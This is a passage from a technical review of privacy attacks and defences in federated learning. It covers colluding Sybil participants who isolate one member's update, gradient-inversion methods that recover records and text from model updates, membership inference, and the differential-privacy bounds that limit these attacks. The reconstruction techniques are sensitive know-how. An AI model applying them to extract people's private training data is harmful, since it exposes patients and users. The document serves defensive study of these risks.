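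A second version of the attack needs no colluders. Like Lam's attack, it compares the sums from different rounds, in this case one round with the target and one without. Nguyen and colleagues wait until training has nearly finished, when the model hardly changes between rounds, so that they don't have to send the same model twice.

They tested this version with 50 participants, who each held about 1,000 images, and a server that selected six of them per round. After 100 rounds of training, they ran the attack and used the result to guess whether particular images were in the target's training data. They guessed correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

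### Google's own devices in Gboard training

*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which the server fills the rest of the target's round with Sybils to reconstruct the target's data. As evidence that a real operator could do this, the paper cites an experiment Google ran on its Gboard keyboard.

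In the original paper, *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data* (2020), Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues trained a model to predict the next word for people typing in Spanish, and tested whether it would memorize rare phrases. They created 189 synthetic devices, loaded them with random five-word phrases and sentences from public text, and let them train alongside real phones. Training took 2,000 rounds of 20,000 devices each, over about three weeks.

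Each synthetic device took part in about 1,150 of the 2,000 rounds, which is 10 to 100 times the rate of a real phone. The synthetic devices were always available and ignored a scheduling rule that makes a phone wait before taking part again.

The experiment shows that an operator can add its own devices to a live system and exempt them from the limits on other devices, but not that Google filled a round with them. The synthetic devices took up about 109 of the 20,000 places in an average round, or roughly 0.5%. To isolate one phone's update, Google would have needed 19,999 devices in a round of that size, or a much smaller round, though the operator also sets the round size.

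Boenisch and colleagues write that the experiment also demonstrated the server's power to choose who takes part. The original paper, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, doesn't really support this. They only made their devices available for random sampling, though ignoring the scheduling rule raised the devices' odds of being selected. They also assumed a trusted server, because they were studying what an outsider could extract from the finished model.

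Their paper does describe a selection problem that affects honest servers too. The server can sample only from phones that are connected, and Google had only an estimate of the total number of phones, 4 million. The team added noise to the updates but did not claim a formal privacy guarantee, because the usual proof assumes random sampling from a population of known size.

Google later adopted a training method that doesn't need this assumption, as *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) explains. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), the first Gboard model with a formal guarantee went live in February 2022, and by 2023 Google required differential privacy for all new Gboard language models.

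### Is such a coalition realistic?

Zheng and colleagues left this attack out of their threat model because participants are numerous and spread over a wide area. Jiang and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to register a huge number of fake identities to control most of a large population, and registration can require proof of identity. Hong Kong Post, for example, asks for a personal ID before issuing a digital certificate. They add that running that many devices would also be expensive.

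The argument is persuasive if selection is random. To have even a 1% chance of taking the other 99 places in a round of 100, colluders would have to make up about 95.5% of the population. With 100,000 honest phones, that means about 2.1 million fake ones. But if the server chooses who takes part, 99 fake phones are enough. The number of fake phones needed then depends on the size of a round, typically a few hundred participants, and hardly at all on the size of the population.

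Boenisch and colleagues accept that Sybil devices cost money, and they expect the attack only from those who can afford it. They also consider rogue employees. Two or three people can usually approve a change to a company's code, so a small group might carry out the attack without the company's knowledge. The server would need to run the attack in only a few rounds, and the model would still train well in the others. The objection about numbers therefore looks weak for large systems whose participants cannot check the selection.

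The objection depends on a large pool of participants, which small projects don't have. Jiang and colleagues note that with only tens or hundreds of participants, all of them can train in every round, so a coalition doesn't need to manipulate the selection.

### Minimum round sizes and identity checks

The simplest defence is to require a minimum number of participants. In Gboard, a round fails if fewer phones than the minimum take part. This prevents the server from averaging the updates of just two or three phones, but Sybils also count towards the minimum.

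Registering identities makes Sybils harder to create. Each participant records a public key in a directory and may have to show an identity document first. This helps only if the server's operator can't add entries at will, and Boenisch and colleagues warn that a malicious server could register its Sybils before training begins. They also point out that requiring participants to prove they computed their updates correctly wouldn't help, because the server can subtract a correct update as easily as a false one. For the same reason, a tool that detects suspicious updates may not flag these Sybils.

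Hospitals are easier to check than phones because public authorities license them. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) proposes that a licensing board or health ministry issue each hospital a digital credential. A program on a blockchain would then accept updates only from hospitals with a valid credential.

A test of the credential check used records of 546,028 hospital admissions, divided among ten simulated hospitals, and added up to 15 Sybils, or 60% of all participants. The check rejected every Sybil. By comparison, several averaging rules designed to resist sabotage failed once half the participants were Sybils training on real records with reversed labels. The check added about 1% to training time on a local test network.

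These tests measured sabotage rather than loss of privacy. The design assumes that the issuer and the server are honest, and it does not address attacks that infer data from updates. It would stop an outsider from posing as nine hospitals. However, nine licensed hospitals colluding against the tenth would all pass the check, because they already have valid credentials.

### Letting participants select themselves

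Lotto, the system by Jiang and colleagues, takes most of the selection away from the server. Each participant runs its own lottery using a verifiable random function, which takes a private key and an input and produces a random-looking number and a proof. Anyone with the matching public key can check the proof. Each pair of key and input has only one valid result, so a participant can't draw again to get a better number.

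To select 100 participants from 100,000, Lotto works as follows:

1. Before training, each participant registers with an independent key registry, which gives it a key pair for the lottery.
2. The server announces the round number and the size of the population. Participants refuse to continue if the population is smaller than a minimum they have set.
3. Each participant feeds the round number into the function. If its result is in the lowest 0.13% of the possible range, it volunteers and sends the server its number and proof. About 130 participants do so.
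4. The server picks 100 of the volunteers at random and sends them the full list, with everyone's numbers and proofs. If fewer than 100 volunteered, it cancels the round.
5. Each participant checks that the round number is new, that the list has exactly 100 entries including its own, and that every number is valid and low enough.
6. The participants sign the list and check each other's signatures, so the server can't show them different lists.

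Lotto aims for 130 volunteers because a target of 100 would often produce too few. The surplus lets a malicious server cheat by dropping 30 honest volunteers. If 1% of the population colludes, the 130 volunteers include 1.3 colluders on average, so cheating raises their average share of the round from 1% to about 1.3%.

The minimum population in step 2 prevents a much worse form of cheating, in which the server claims that only 1,000 phones exist. That claim would raise the cut-off from 0.13% to 13%, so about 130 of the 1,000 colluders would volunteer. The server could then drop honest volunteers until colluders filled 99 of the 100 places. Participants therefore need a realistic idea of how many others there are.

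Lotto also relies on the registry to generate the lottery keys. Nguyen and colleagues describe a simpler scheme without this protection, in which a public formula selects participants from their registered keys and the round number. Colluders can wait until everyone else has registered, then try different keys until they find ones that will put them in the same round as the target. Nguyen and colleagues propose a protocol that takes the lottery's input from a blockchain, so colluders can't test their keys against it in advance.

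In a population of 200,000 with 1,000 colluders and rounds of 200, a server that selects participants freely can always push the colluders' share of a round above 5%. Jiang and colleagues calculate that Lotto reduces the chance of this to about 1.3 in 10 million.

In tests with up to 700 participants, Lotto made rounds at most about 10% longer and added less than 1% to network traffic. The participants' share of the work took up to 40% longer, but this barely lengthened the rounds because participants work in parallel with the server.

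Some operators don't want random selection, because training is faster with devices that are quick or have especially useful data. Lotto lets the server exclude the least useful devices first and then select randomly from the rest. A malicious server could exclude only honest devices. If 5% of the population colludes and the server excludes 75%, colluders could make up 20% of the devices that remain.

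### What a partial coalition can do

Limiting the colluders' share is worthwhile even when they cannot fill a round. In some systems, each participant adds a small part of the noise that differential privacy requires, and colluders can leave theirs out. The privacy budget, ε, measures the strength of the protection, with lower values meaning stronger privacy.

Jiang and colleagues calculated the effect for 700 participants training for 50 rounds, with 70 selected at random each time. If colluders make up 40% of the participants in each round and withhold their noise, a planned privacy budget of ε = 6 becomes 11.8, even though they haven't broken secure aggregation. An ε of 6 means roughly that one participant's data can make any given result up to 400 times as likely. At 11.8, the factor is about 130,000.

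In another of their calculations, a server that selected freely could drive ε up to 265, while Lotto kept it at 1.8.

Lotto can do this only because most of the population in that example is honest. It aims to keep the colluders' share of a round close to their share of the population. If all but one of the registered participants collude, even a perfectly fair lottery will fill the rest of the round with colluders whenever it selects the honest one.

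### Asking participants to audit the server

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) has participants check more of the server's work than just the participant list. It addresses training methods that link the noise in each round to the noise in earlier rounds, which reduces the total noise needed. A malicious server could repeat a round with a different group that includes Sybils, and use the link between the two results to work out the earlier noise. It could then remove that noise from past updates. The honest participants wouldn't notice the repetition because the group has changed.

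In their system, the server adds up the updates inside protected hardware, which is designed to keep its contents hidden even from the operator. Each round has four steps:

1. The server loads the record of past rounds into the hardware, including who took part and what noise it added.
2. The hardware produces a proof that this record is genuine and up to date.
3. A randomly chosen group of participants checks the proof.
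4. If the check succeeds, the hardware completes the sum and adds the noise. Otherwise it stops.

The operator can't choose the auditors, so he can't make sure they are all colluders. Takagi and Hasegawa put the chance of a forged proof getting through at around 1 in 100 million. The extra work for each participant is small and doesn't grow with the size of the system.

Like Lotto, this depends on having enough honest participants to draw from, because the auditors come from the same population as everyone else. If all but one of the members of that population collude, a random group of auditors will usually contain only colluders, who can approve a false record. The honest participant's protection would then depend on whether it was an auditor itself.

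### Advice from a draft internet standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on a protocol for collecting statistics from many devices. Each device splits its value between two servers so that neither can read it alone. The latest version, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), is still a draft. It is dated 21 October 2026, and the working group lists it as needing revision.

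Geoghegan and colleagues warn, as *Prio* does, that whoever collects the statistics can submit their own values and subtract them from the total. They also warn that in one mode of the protocol, the leading server chooses which reports go into each batch, so it could build a batch from a single device's reports.

Suggested remedies include having the servers authenticate devices, limit how many reports each one sends, and check that a batch contains enough different devices. But authentication is optional, because an app that doesn't ask its users to log in has no obvious way to identify them. Devices can also send their reports through a proxy that removes identifying details such as network addresses, which makes it harder to single out a particular person. Colluders who supplied every other value in a batch can still work out the last one, though they may not know whose it is.

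The servers must also enforce a minimum batch size. The draft doesn't recommend a number, because the right one depends on the application. Sybils can count toward any minimum the servers choose.

The last remedy, differential privacy, is the only one that Geoghegan and colleagues describe as working against someone who knows every value in a batch except one. They write that the remaining value is "still formally protected".

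## From an isolated update to training data

After the subtraction, the colluding hospitals in the earlier example have the third hospital's update, (−1, 4). Nobody could read a diagnosis from those two numbers, but a real update contains millions or billions of numbers. The colluders know how each one depends on the training data because they run the same training program.

To compute an update, the program feeds an example into the model, measures the error in the prediction, and calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The results, one number per weight, form the gradient. How much each weight affects the error depends on the example, so the gradient contains information about it. An attacker can recover the example from the gradients of some layers by simple division.

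### Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient

Take a model that predicts a patient's risk from age and blood pressure. In its first layer, which is fully connected, each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results, and then adds one more number called the bias:

z = w₁ · age + w₂ · blood pressure + b

Let δ stand for how quickly the error changes as z changes. A small change in w₁ changes z by that amount times the patient's age, so the gradient for w₁ is δ · age. In the same way, the gradient for w₂ is δ · blood pressure. A small change in b changes z by exactly that amount, so the gradient for b is just δ. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient therefore gives the input:

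(δ · age, δ · blood pressure) / δ = (age, blood pressure)

For a 40-year-old with a blood pressure of 120 and δ = 0.5, the gradient is (20, 60) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. The attacker divides 20 and 60 by 0.5 to recover the patient's age and blood pressure, 40 and 120. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this derivation, which works for any neuron whose bias gradient isn't zero. In a later layer, the same division recovers only that layer's input, which the earlier layers have already transformed.

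A hospital usually averages the gradients over a batch of patients, which mixes their data. Suppose the batch also contains a 70-year-old with a blood pressure of 150, for whom δ = 0.25. This patient's gradient is (17.5, 37.5) for the weights and 0.25 for the bias. The two patients' gradients add up to (37.5, 97.5) for the weights and 0.75 for the bias, and dividing the first by the second gives (50, 130). Averaging halves all three numbers, so the result stays the same. The attacker gets a weighted average that matches neither patient, in which the 40-year-old counts twice as much because that patient's δ is twice as large.

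Larger layers often let the attacker separate the patients' data. If the neurons use the ReLU, each is active for some patients and not for others. Suppose another neuron in the layer is active only for the 70-year-old. Dividing its weight gradients by its bias gradient gives (70, 150) exactly. If the attacker also works out that patient's label, the outcome the model was supposed to predict, they can compute the patient's whole gradient and subtract it from the total to get the 40-year-old's gradient.

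Decoders for some error-correcting codes use this kind of step-by-step subtraction, known as peeling. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) base an attack on peeling in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*. The attack recovers 94 to 100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128, along with their labels, from a single gradient of an honestly trained network. Earlier attacks that worked from a single round recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker fully controlled the model.

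### Telling a real record from a blend

An attacker can often see that a reconstructed photograph is two photographs on top of each other. A mix of two medical records is much harder to spot, because the result can look like a plausible patient, such as a 50-year-old with a blood pressure of 130.

Diana and colleagues show how a malicious server can solve this problem. The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias, so that each neuron responds to records above a different cut-off. After some rescaling, the difference between two neighbouring neurons' gradients contains contributions only from records in the slice between their cut-offs. In each round, the server divides the slices that contain records more finely, and an algebraic test shows when it has separated the records in a slice.

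They tested the attack on a participant with 2,048 census records who computed one gradient over all of them in each round. The server recovered every record in 11 rounds and produced no false ones. An earlier attack needed 20 rounds. After four rounds, it had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records along with about 430 false ones, and the attacker couldn't tell them apart.

A client-only coalition can't send the honest participant a specially prepared model. Malicious colluders might come close, because they supply n-1 of the n updates in the average and can give the model almost any weights if the server doesn't check what they send. The honest participant's update would still shift the weights slightly from the values the colluders wanted. Since this attack needs identical weights in every neuron, it's unclear how well it would work after that shift.

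### Guessing inputs until the gradients match

Many models don't allow such a clean division. The more general method is gradient matching, which Ligeng Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2019:

1. The attacker starts with a random input, such as an image of pure noise.
2. He computes the gradient that this input would produce on the current model.
3. He measures how far it is from the gradient he has isolated.
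4. He adjusts the input slightly to reduce the distance, then repeats from step 2, often thousands of times.

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, write the attacker's goal as

x̂ = the x′ that minimises ‖∇L(w, x′) − g‖²

Here g is the isolated gradient, w the model's weights, and ∇L(w, x′) the gradient that the guess x′ would produce. For a batch, the attacker adjusts all the guessed inputs together. Before doing so, the attacker can often work out the labels from the last layer's gradient.

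Quite different inputs can produce nearly the same gradient. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) shows reconstructions that contain roughly the right pieces of an image in the wrong places. Attackers deal with this by favouring smooth images, or by searching only among images that a generative model can produce. The second approach gives more realistic pictures, but the generative model may have invented some of the detail, so a sharp reconstruction isn't necessarily accurate.

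### Text from language-model updates

Text is in one way easier to recover than images, because a language model uses a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The attacker only has to find out which tokens are in the participant's text and in what order.

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. In the layers that compute attention, the weight gradient consists entirely of combinations of the vectors that entered the layer. If a batch had two tokens and each vector had three numbers, all the combinations would lie in a single plane. The attacker could find that plane from the gradient and rule out any token whose vector lies off it. The same method works in thousands of dimensions, provided the batch has fewer tokens than a vector has numbers. DAGER, a 2024 attack by Ivo Petrov and colleagues, tests candidate tokens this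 way.

DAGER performs poorly when a batch contains several long texts. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) uses the gradient to shortlist likely tokens, assembles them into candidate sentences, then searches for a small set of sentences whose gradients add up to the observed one. On batches of 16 film reviews and the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, this attack scored 76.4 out of 100 for overlap with the original text, compared with 31.6 for DAGER. The paper's appendix reports some other scores under a different measure of overlap, so the exact values are a little uncertain, but the gap is large. The attack still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128.

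The attack doesn't need much hardware either. Against the smaller model GPT-2, attacking a batch of 16 reviews took 11 to 22 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces DAGER's yes-or-no test with a distance that the attacker can gradually reduce. Against Google's Gemma-3-4B, the attack recovered passages of 16 tokens with a word-overlap score of 98.8 for a single passage and 92.2 for batches of eight. Gemma reads from left to right, so the attacker can recover one token at a time. In models that read the whole passage at once, every token affects all the others, so the attacker has to recover them together. The score for such models fell to 60.3 for 16 passages.

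These are small amounts of text, 256 tokens at most. The attack also assumes the attacker knows the number of passages and the length of each. The signal fades as the number of tokens approaches the length of a vector, because the combinations then fill the whole space and no token can be ruled out.

### Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters

Participants who adapt a large pretrained model often use LoRA, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a few small matrices alongside them. This makes updates much smaller and might also make them safer, since the attacker has far fewer numbers to work with.

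Badiya and colleagues find that it does weaken the signal in models that classify images, but not enough to stop an attack. They have the server add trainable position values to each layer, which help the model track where each piece of an image belongs. The gradients of these values help the attacker put the pieces back in order. On small images, this improved an existing attack by 10.14 decibels, cutting the squared error per pixel to roughly a tenth. Most tests used updates computed from a single image.

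The paper calls this server honest but curious because it announces the design openly and participants follow it as agreed. That description is generous, since the server picks the design to make reconstruction easier. A participant would still have little reason to object, because the change adds almost no computation and can improve the model's accuracy. In a small project, the other partners could propose it together.

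In *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026), a malicious server gives participants a poisoned pretrained model that makes them embed their data in the adapter gradients, from which the server recovers both text and images. A participant that downloads the pretrained model from its original publisher would at least notice if the server's copy was different.

### Why some studies find reconstruction hard

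*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) questions whether these attacks threaten real projects. It examines gradient matching by a semi-honest server against image-classification and object-detection models, and concludes that reconstruction is improbable in modern models tuned for performance, even if the update comes from a single image.

*CENSOR* (2025), which proposes a defence, tests five attacks on images and finds that most succeed only early in training. Only one still produces high-quality images after the first few epochs (passes through the data). A likely reason is that the gradient shrinks as the model learns to fit its examples.

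The feasibility study is about attackers who search for a matching input, so its findings are consistent with Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack, which solves for the inputs directly and recovers nearly every photograph in a batch of 128. Their result also applies to training in which each participant sends one gradient from one batch.

Many participants instead take several training steps and send only the total change in the model. Each step starts from a slightly different model, and the attacker sees only the first and last versions. The total change combines the gradients from all the steps, so dividing one part of it by another no longer recovers a training record exactly.

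How much this helps depends on how much the model changes. Li and Li tested their text attack on GPT-2 with participants who made up to 20 passes through their data before sending an update. The overlap score fell only from 99.1 after two passes to 95.7 after 20. When participants made ten passes with a learning rate ten times lower, the score was 99.8. With a low learning rate, which fine-tuning often uses, the model hardly changes between steps, so the total is close to a sum of gradients from the same model.

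The sceptics therefore have a good case on photographs, at least when the attacker uses gradient matching and the training is honest and takes many local steps. Their case is much weaker when institutions fine-tune a language model on small batches of confidential text.

### Finding out who is in the data, and what it has in common

An attacker who can't reconstruct a record may still be able to tell whether it was in the training data. This is called membership inference. If a model was trained only on records of patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was used reveals that they have it.

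In an early test by Melis and colleagues, two participants, one of them the attacker, trained a model on reviews of doctors. The attacker listed the words whose rows in the model had changed, then checked whether every word of a particular review was on the list. The method never missed a review that the other participant had used. With batches of 32 reviews, 92% of its positive answers were correct. With batches of 512, this fell to 62%, because a long list of words also matches many reviews that the participant never used.

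They also looked for properties of the data unrelated to the model's purpose. The attacker collects photos of people with and without sunglasses, computes gradients from each set on the current model, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. Given the other participant's update, the classifier estimates whether that batch included photos of people wearing sunglasses.

In one of these tests, the model was learning to recognise gender, and the attacks scored an AUC between 0.91 and 1.0 for race and eyewear. AUC is the chance that the attacker ranks a batch with the property above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The conditions favoured the attacker, because every photo in a batch counted as having the property did have it. But in another test, the attacker could often detect a particular person when only half of the photos in a batch showed that person. The attacker could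 also tell when someone appeared in the data and when they disappeared, which might reveal a new relationship or a change of doctor.

Newer attacks combine evidence from many rounds. *An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning* (Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez, 2025) describes an attacker who trains a separate model on similar data and records the size of each example's gradient in each round, for both training examples and held-out ones. The attacker then uses these measurements to train a simple classifier that predicts whether a given record was in the target's training data. The gap between the two groups grew as training went on. Membership inference can therefore improve later in training, whereas reconstruction tends to work best early. A coalition that isolates the target's update in every round can attempt both.

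### What isolation adds

Most research on inversion assumes that the server sees each participant's update separately. Attacks that only need to observe an update work just as well for a coalition that has isolated the update by subtraction.

Isolating one participant's update also leaves fewer records mixed together. If ten hospitals each compute a gradient from 16 reports, the average covers 160 reports. After the colluders subtract their own gradients, they have to untangle only 16. That reduction is roughly the difference between the hardest and the moderate batches that Li and Li tested. The honest hospital's own reports are still averaged together, so a hospital that averages over thousands of records keeps that protection.

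Attacks that infer properties of the training data follow the same pattern. With 12 participants, the AUC of the attacks by Melis and colleagues dropped to about 0.8, and it declined further as more joined. If 11 of the 12 collude, the colluders are back in the two-party case. They also know whose data they are inferring properties of, which an attacker who sees only an average may never find out.

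Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez measured the effect on membership inference directly, with three participants who each held 10,000 small images:

| What the attacker sees | AUC on images | AUC on shopping records |
|---|---|---|
| Only the average, as a single participant | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| The target's own updates, as a semi-honest server | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| The target's own updates, as a server that also trains the target apart from the others | 0.97 | 0.74 |

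The researchers didn't test colluding participants. But two colluders who subtract their updates would have the same information as the semi-honest server, so on images they could probably go from 0.78 to about 0.95. On the shopping records, isolation made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that large image models retain more information about individual examples than simpler models trained on tabular data do.

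An attack with an AUC of 0.95 can still produce many false positives. The semi-honest server identified 95% of the images that were in the data, but it also wrongly flagged about 17% of those that weren't. If only one in 100 candidates had been in the data, about 95% of the positive answers would be wrong. The attack is more dangerous when the attacker already has good reason to think a candidate was in the data.

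The same paper reports an AUC of 0.93 for guessing whether a tumour in a known patient record was large or small. This is weaker evidence of a leak than it looks, because the dataset also lists the tumour's radius and perimeter, and anyone who knows those can estimate its area without seeing an update.

### Pruning, compression and other informal defences

Participants can alter their updates before sending them, for instance by pruning, which keeps only the largest numbers in the gradient and sets the rest to zero. In the example of the 40-year-old, the gradient was (20, 60) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Pruning the smallest number sets the bias gradient to zero, so the attacker can no longer divide by it but can still see that the patient's blood pressure is three times their age.

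An attacker who knows about a defence can also adapt to it. Against pruning, he can ignore the zeros and match only the remaining values. Another defence, Soteria, hides part of the last fully connected layer's gradient, so he can leave out that layer and match the others. Ren and Zhang note that many defences of this kind have trouble with adaptive attacks.

Melis and colleagues tried several simple defences against their own attacks. When participants shared only 10% of their gradients, the AUC for guessing which region a text's author came from fell from 0.93 to 0.84. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training, made the attack stronger. Limiting the model to common inputs worked in a test with location data, where the share of the attack's positive answers that were correct fell from 91% to 52%, but by then the model itself was no better than guessing.

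A defense that stops one attack can still fail against another. Kalikman and colleagues rounded the gradients of Gemma-3-4B to a 16-bit format that is common in training. DAGER's score dropped to zero, which might have convinced a hospital that rounding was enough. But on the same rounded gradients, the score of their own attack dropped only from 99.1 to 94.5. Their attack can also recover some text from gradients with a little random noise.

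Ren and Zhang propose NODE, a more careful method that adds noise only at right angles to the true gradient. The altered gradient keeps a fixed part of the original direction, so the model can still learn. In their tests on photographs and chest X-rays, NODE gave a better balance between accuracy and protection than earlier defences. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, an altered gradient can't lead back to the original input. But the proof assumes an attacker who looks for inputs that match the altered gradient exactly. An attacker who knows how NODE works would try to allow for the noise, and a coalition that isolates many similar updates from the same hospital might average some of it away.

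## Client-level differential privacy and what it proves

Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn from the results of training, whatever method they use. A hospital that instead chooses a defence by testing it against known attacks can't rule out that a new attack will succeed.

### The definition, with participants as the unit

Most early research on private machine learning protected single training examples. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) applies the definition to everything one user contributes. Let D be the collection of all participants' datasets, and D′ the same collection with one participant's whole dataset added or removed. Let M be the training process, including its random noise, and S any set of results it might produce. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private at the client level if, for every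 such D, D′ and S,

P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

With ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, one participant's data can raise the probability of any result to at most about 7.4 times what it would be without that data, plus 0.001 percentage points.

The definition suits an N-1 attack because the inequality must hold for every D. In the three-hospital example, it must hold whether the first two hospitals have ordinary scans, blank scans or scans designed to expose the third. The guarantee therefore holds even against an attacker who knows or chose all of the first two hospitals' data. Unlike secure aggregation, differential privacy does not depend on the attacker not knowing the other updates.

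Colluders can also change their behaviour during training. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in its definition of privacy, whose inequality must hold for every strategy the colluders might use, including those that respond to everything the server has published so far.

### Clipping, adding noise and averaging

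The standard algorithm needs an honest server. In each round:

1. Each participant computes its update and clips it. If the update's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) is larger than a fixed bound C, the participant scales the whole update down until its norm is C.
2. The server adds up the clipped updates.
3. The server adds random noise to every number in the sum. The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation zC, where z is the noise multiplier.
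4. The server divides the result by a fixed number of participants and applies it to the model.

Suppose the three hospitals use C = 3 and z = 10. The first two updates, (1, 2) and (3, 0), are short enough to stay as they are. The third, (−1, 4), has a norm of about 4.12, so the hospital scales it down to (−0.73, 2.91). The sum is (3.27, 4.91). The noise has a standard deviation of 30 and might come out as (−14, 22), which would make the noisy sum (−10.73, 26.91).

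The colluders can still recover this noisy sum from the new model and subtract their own updates, which total (4, 2). The result, (−14.73, 24.91), reveals very little about (−0.73, 2.91). Noise this large would also ruin a model trained by three hospitals, although averaging over thousands of phones could make it negligible.

If the average is weighted by dataset size, colluders can claim to have tiny datasets and make the honest hospital's update nearly the whole average. With three hospitals, noise chosen for a one-third share would then be about three times too small. McMahan and colleagues prevent this by capping each participant's weight and dividing by either a fixed number or a divisor that can't fall below a set minimum.

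### Why the guarantee holds against n-1 colluders

In a single round, the third hospital could send either its clipped update or only zeros. The colluders send the same updates in both cases. Subtracting these from the noisy sum leaves them with noise centred on the hospital's update in the first case and on zero in the second. Clipping keeps the two centres at most C apart.

The colluders need to look only along the line between the centres to tell the two cases apart. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of zC, however many weights the model has. With z = 10, the shift they must detect is at most a tenth of a standard deviation.

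The protection holds even if the colluders don't clip their own updates. A colluder who sends an enormous update can damage the model, but learns nothing extra by subtracting that update afterwards.

Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, provide a convenient way to measure the leak. Their measure, written ρ (rho), limits how far apart the distributions of results with and without one participant's data can be. If one participant can shift the result by at most Δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, then

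ρ = Δ² / (2σ²)

Here Δ is C and σ is zC, so C cancels and each round costs ρ = 1/(2z²).

The colluders can use what they learn in one round of training to choose their updates for the next. They can also steer the model towards weights that make the honest hospital's gradient more revealing. Bun and Steinke prove that the values of ρ still add up when each computation depends on the results of earlier ones. The colluders' next updates depend on the honest hospital's data only through those earlier results, and the hospital's own next update still has a norm of at most C, so the limit for a single round applies whatever happened before.

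The colluders can process the results however they like without increasing ρ, because the processing uses no further information from the honest participant. This includes subtracting their own updates, averaging over rounds and running any of the inversion attacks.

The last step converts the total ρ into the more familiar ε:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

With z = 10, each round adds 1/200 to ρ, so ρ = 0.5 after 100 rounds. At δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives ε of about 5.3.

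An ε of 5.3 allows a result to become about 200 times as likely, but that is an extreme case. When ρ = 0.5, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is roughly normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, so the ratio would stay below 12 in about 98% of training runs.

These figures compare taking part with not taking part, but colluders in a small project usually know that the honest hospital took part and want to know which data it used. If the definition instead compares two datasets the hospital might have used, the updates from them can point in opposite directions and lie 2C apart. The same noise then gives ρ = 2 and ε of about 11.6. Papers that use different definitions can therefore report very different values of ε for identical training.

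The proof also depends on the server computing a sum or a fixed average. With n participants, colluders can make a median equal the honest participant's value, which gives that participant n times as much influence as it has on an average. For ten hospitals, noise chosen for the average would be ten times too small for the median. Xiang and colleagues use a related rule that discards the highest and lowest values. Their privacy theorem requires fewer than half the participants to be malicious, so it doesn't cover an N-1 attack, although their definition does.

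### What the guarantee means for an attack

*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) calls membership inference the attack that most closely corresponds to a failure of differential privacy. The limit on it follows directly from the definition. Let S be all the results that would lead an attacker to say "this participant's data was used". Then

true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ

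If ε = 2 and the attacker wrongly accuses 1% of non-participants, they can correctly identify at most about 7.4% of participants.

There is a similar limit on reconstruction. Suppose the attacker would have a chance p of guessing the data correctly without seeing any result that depends on it. If the honest participant had stayed out of training, the results would contain nothing about its data, and the attacker's chance would be at most p. Adding the participant can raise that chance only as far as the definition allows:

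chance of reconstruction ≤ e^ε · p + δ

At ε = 2, a 1-in-1,000 guess becomes at most about 0.74%. At ε = 8, the formula gives 298%, which rules out nothing.

The same ε can still protect something that is much harder to guess. An attacker has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing a random nine-digit account number. At ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this rises to at most about 1 in 77,000, and most of that comes from δ. Whether ε = 8 is acceptable therefore depends on how much the attacker already knows.

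"Reconstruction" can mean any goal the attacker sets in advance, such as approximately recovering one scan out of thousands. The starting chance p must then be the chance of achieving that goal by guessing, which may be much higher than the chance of guessing the whole dataset.

For Gaussian noise, going through ε makes the limits look worse than they are. In the example with z = 10 and 100 rounds, ε = 5.3 would let a 1-in-1,000 guess succeed about 20% of the time. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, derive a limit directly from ρ:

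chance of reconstruction ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/p) − √ρ)²)

This holds when ρ is less than ln(1/p). With ρ = 0.5 and the same noise, this calculation gives a limit of about 2.5% for the same guess.

*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tightens the limit further. It uses a curve that gives the lowest possible rate of missed members for each false positive rate, and proves that the same curve limits reconstruction. In the example, this is the curve for telling apart two normal distributions whose centres are one standard deviation apart. The 1-in-1,000 guess then succeeds at most 1.8% of the time, and an attacker who accepts 1% false positives can identify at most about 9% of participants.

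The protection is much weaker if the colluders have narrowed the honest hospital's data to two candidate datasets. In the worst case, they could pick the right one about 84% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. That case requires the two datasets to produce full-length updates in opposite directions in every round, so a real attack would probably do less well.

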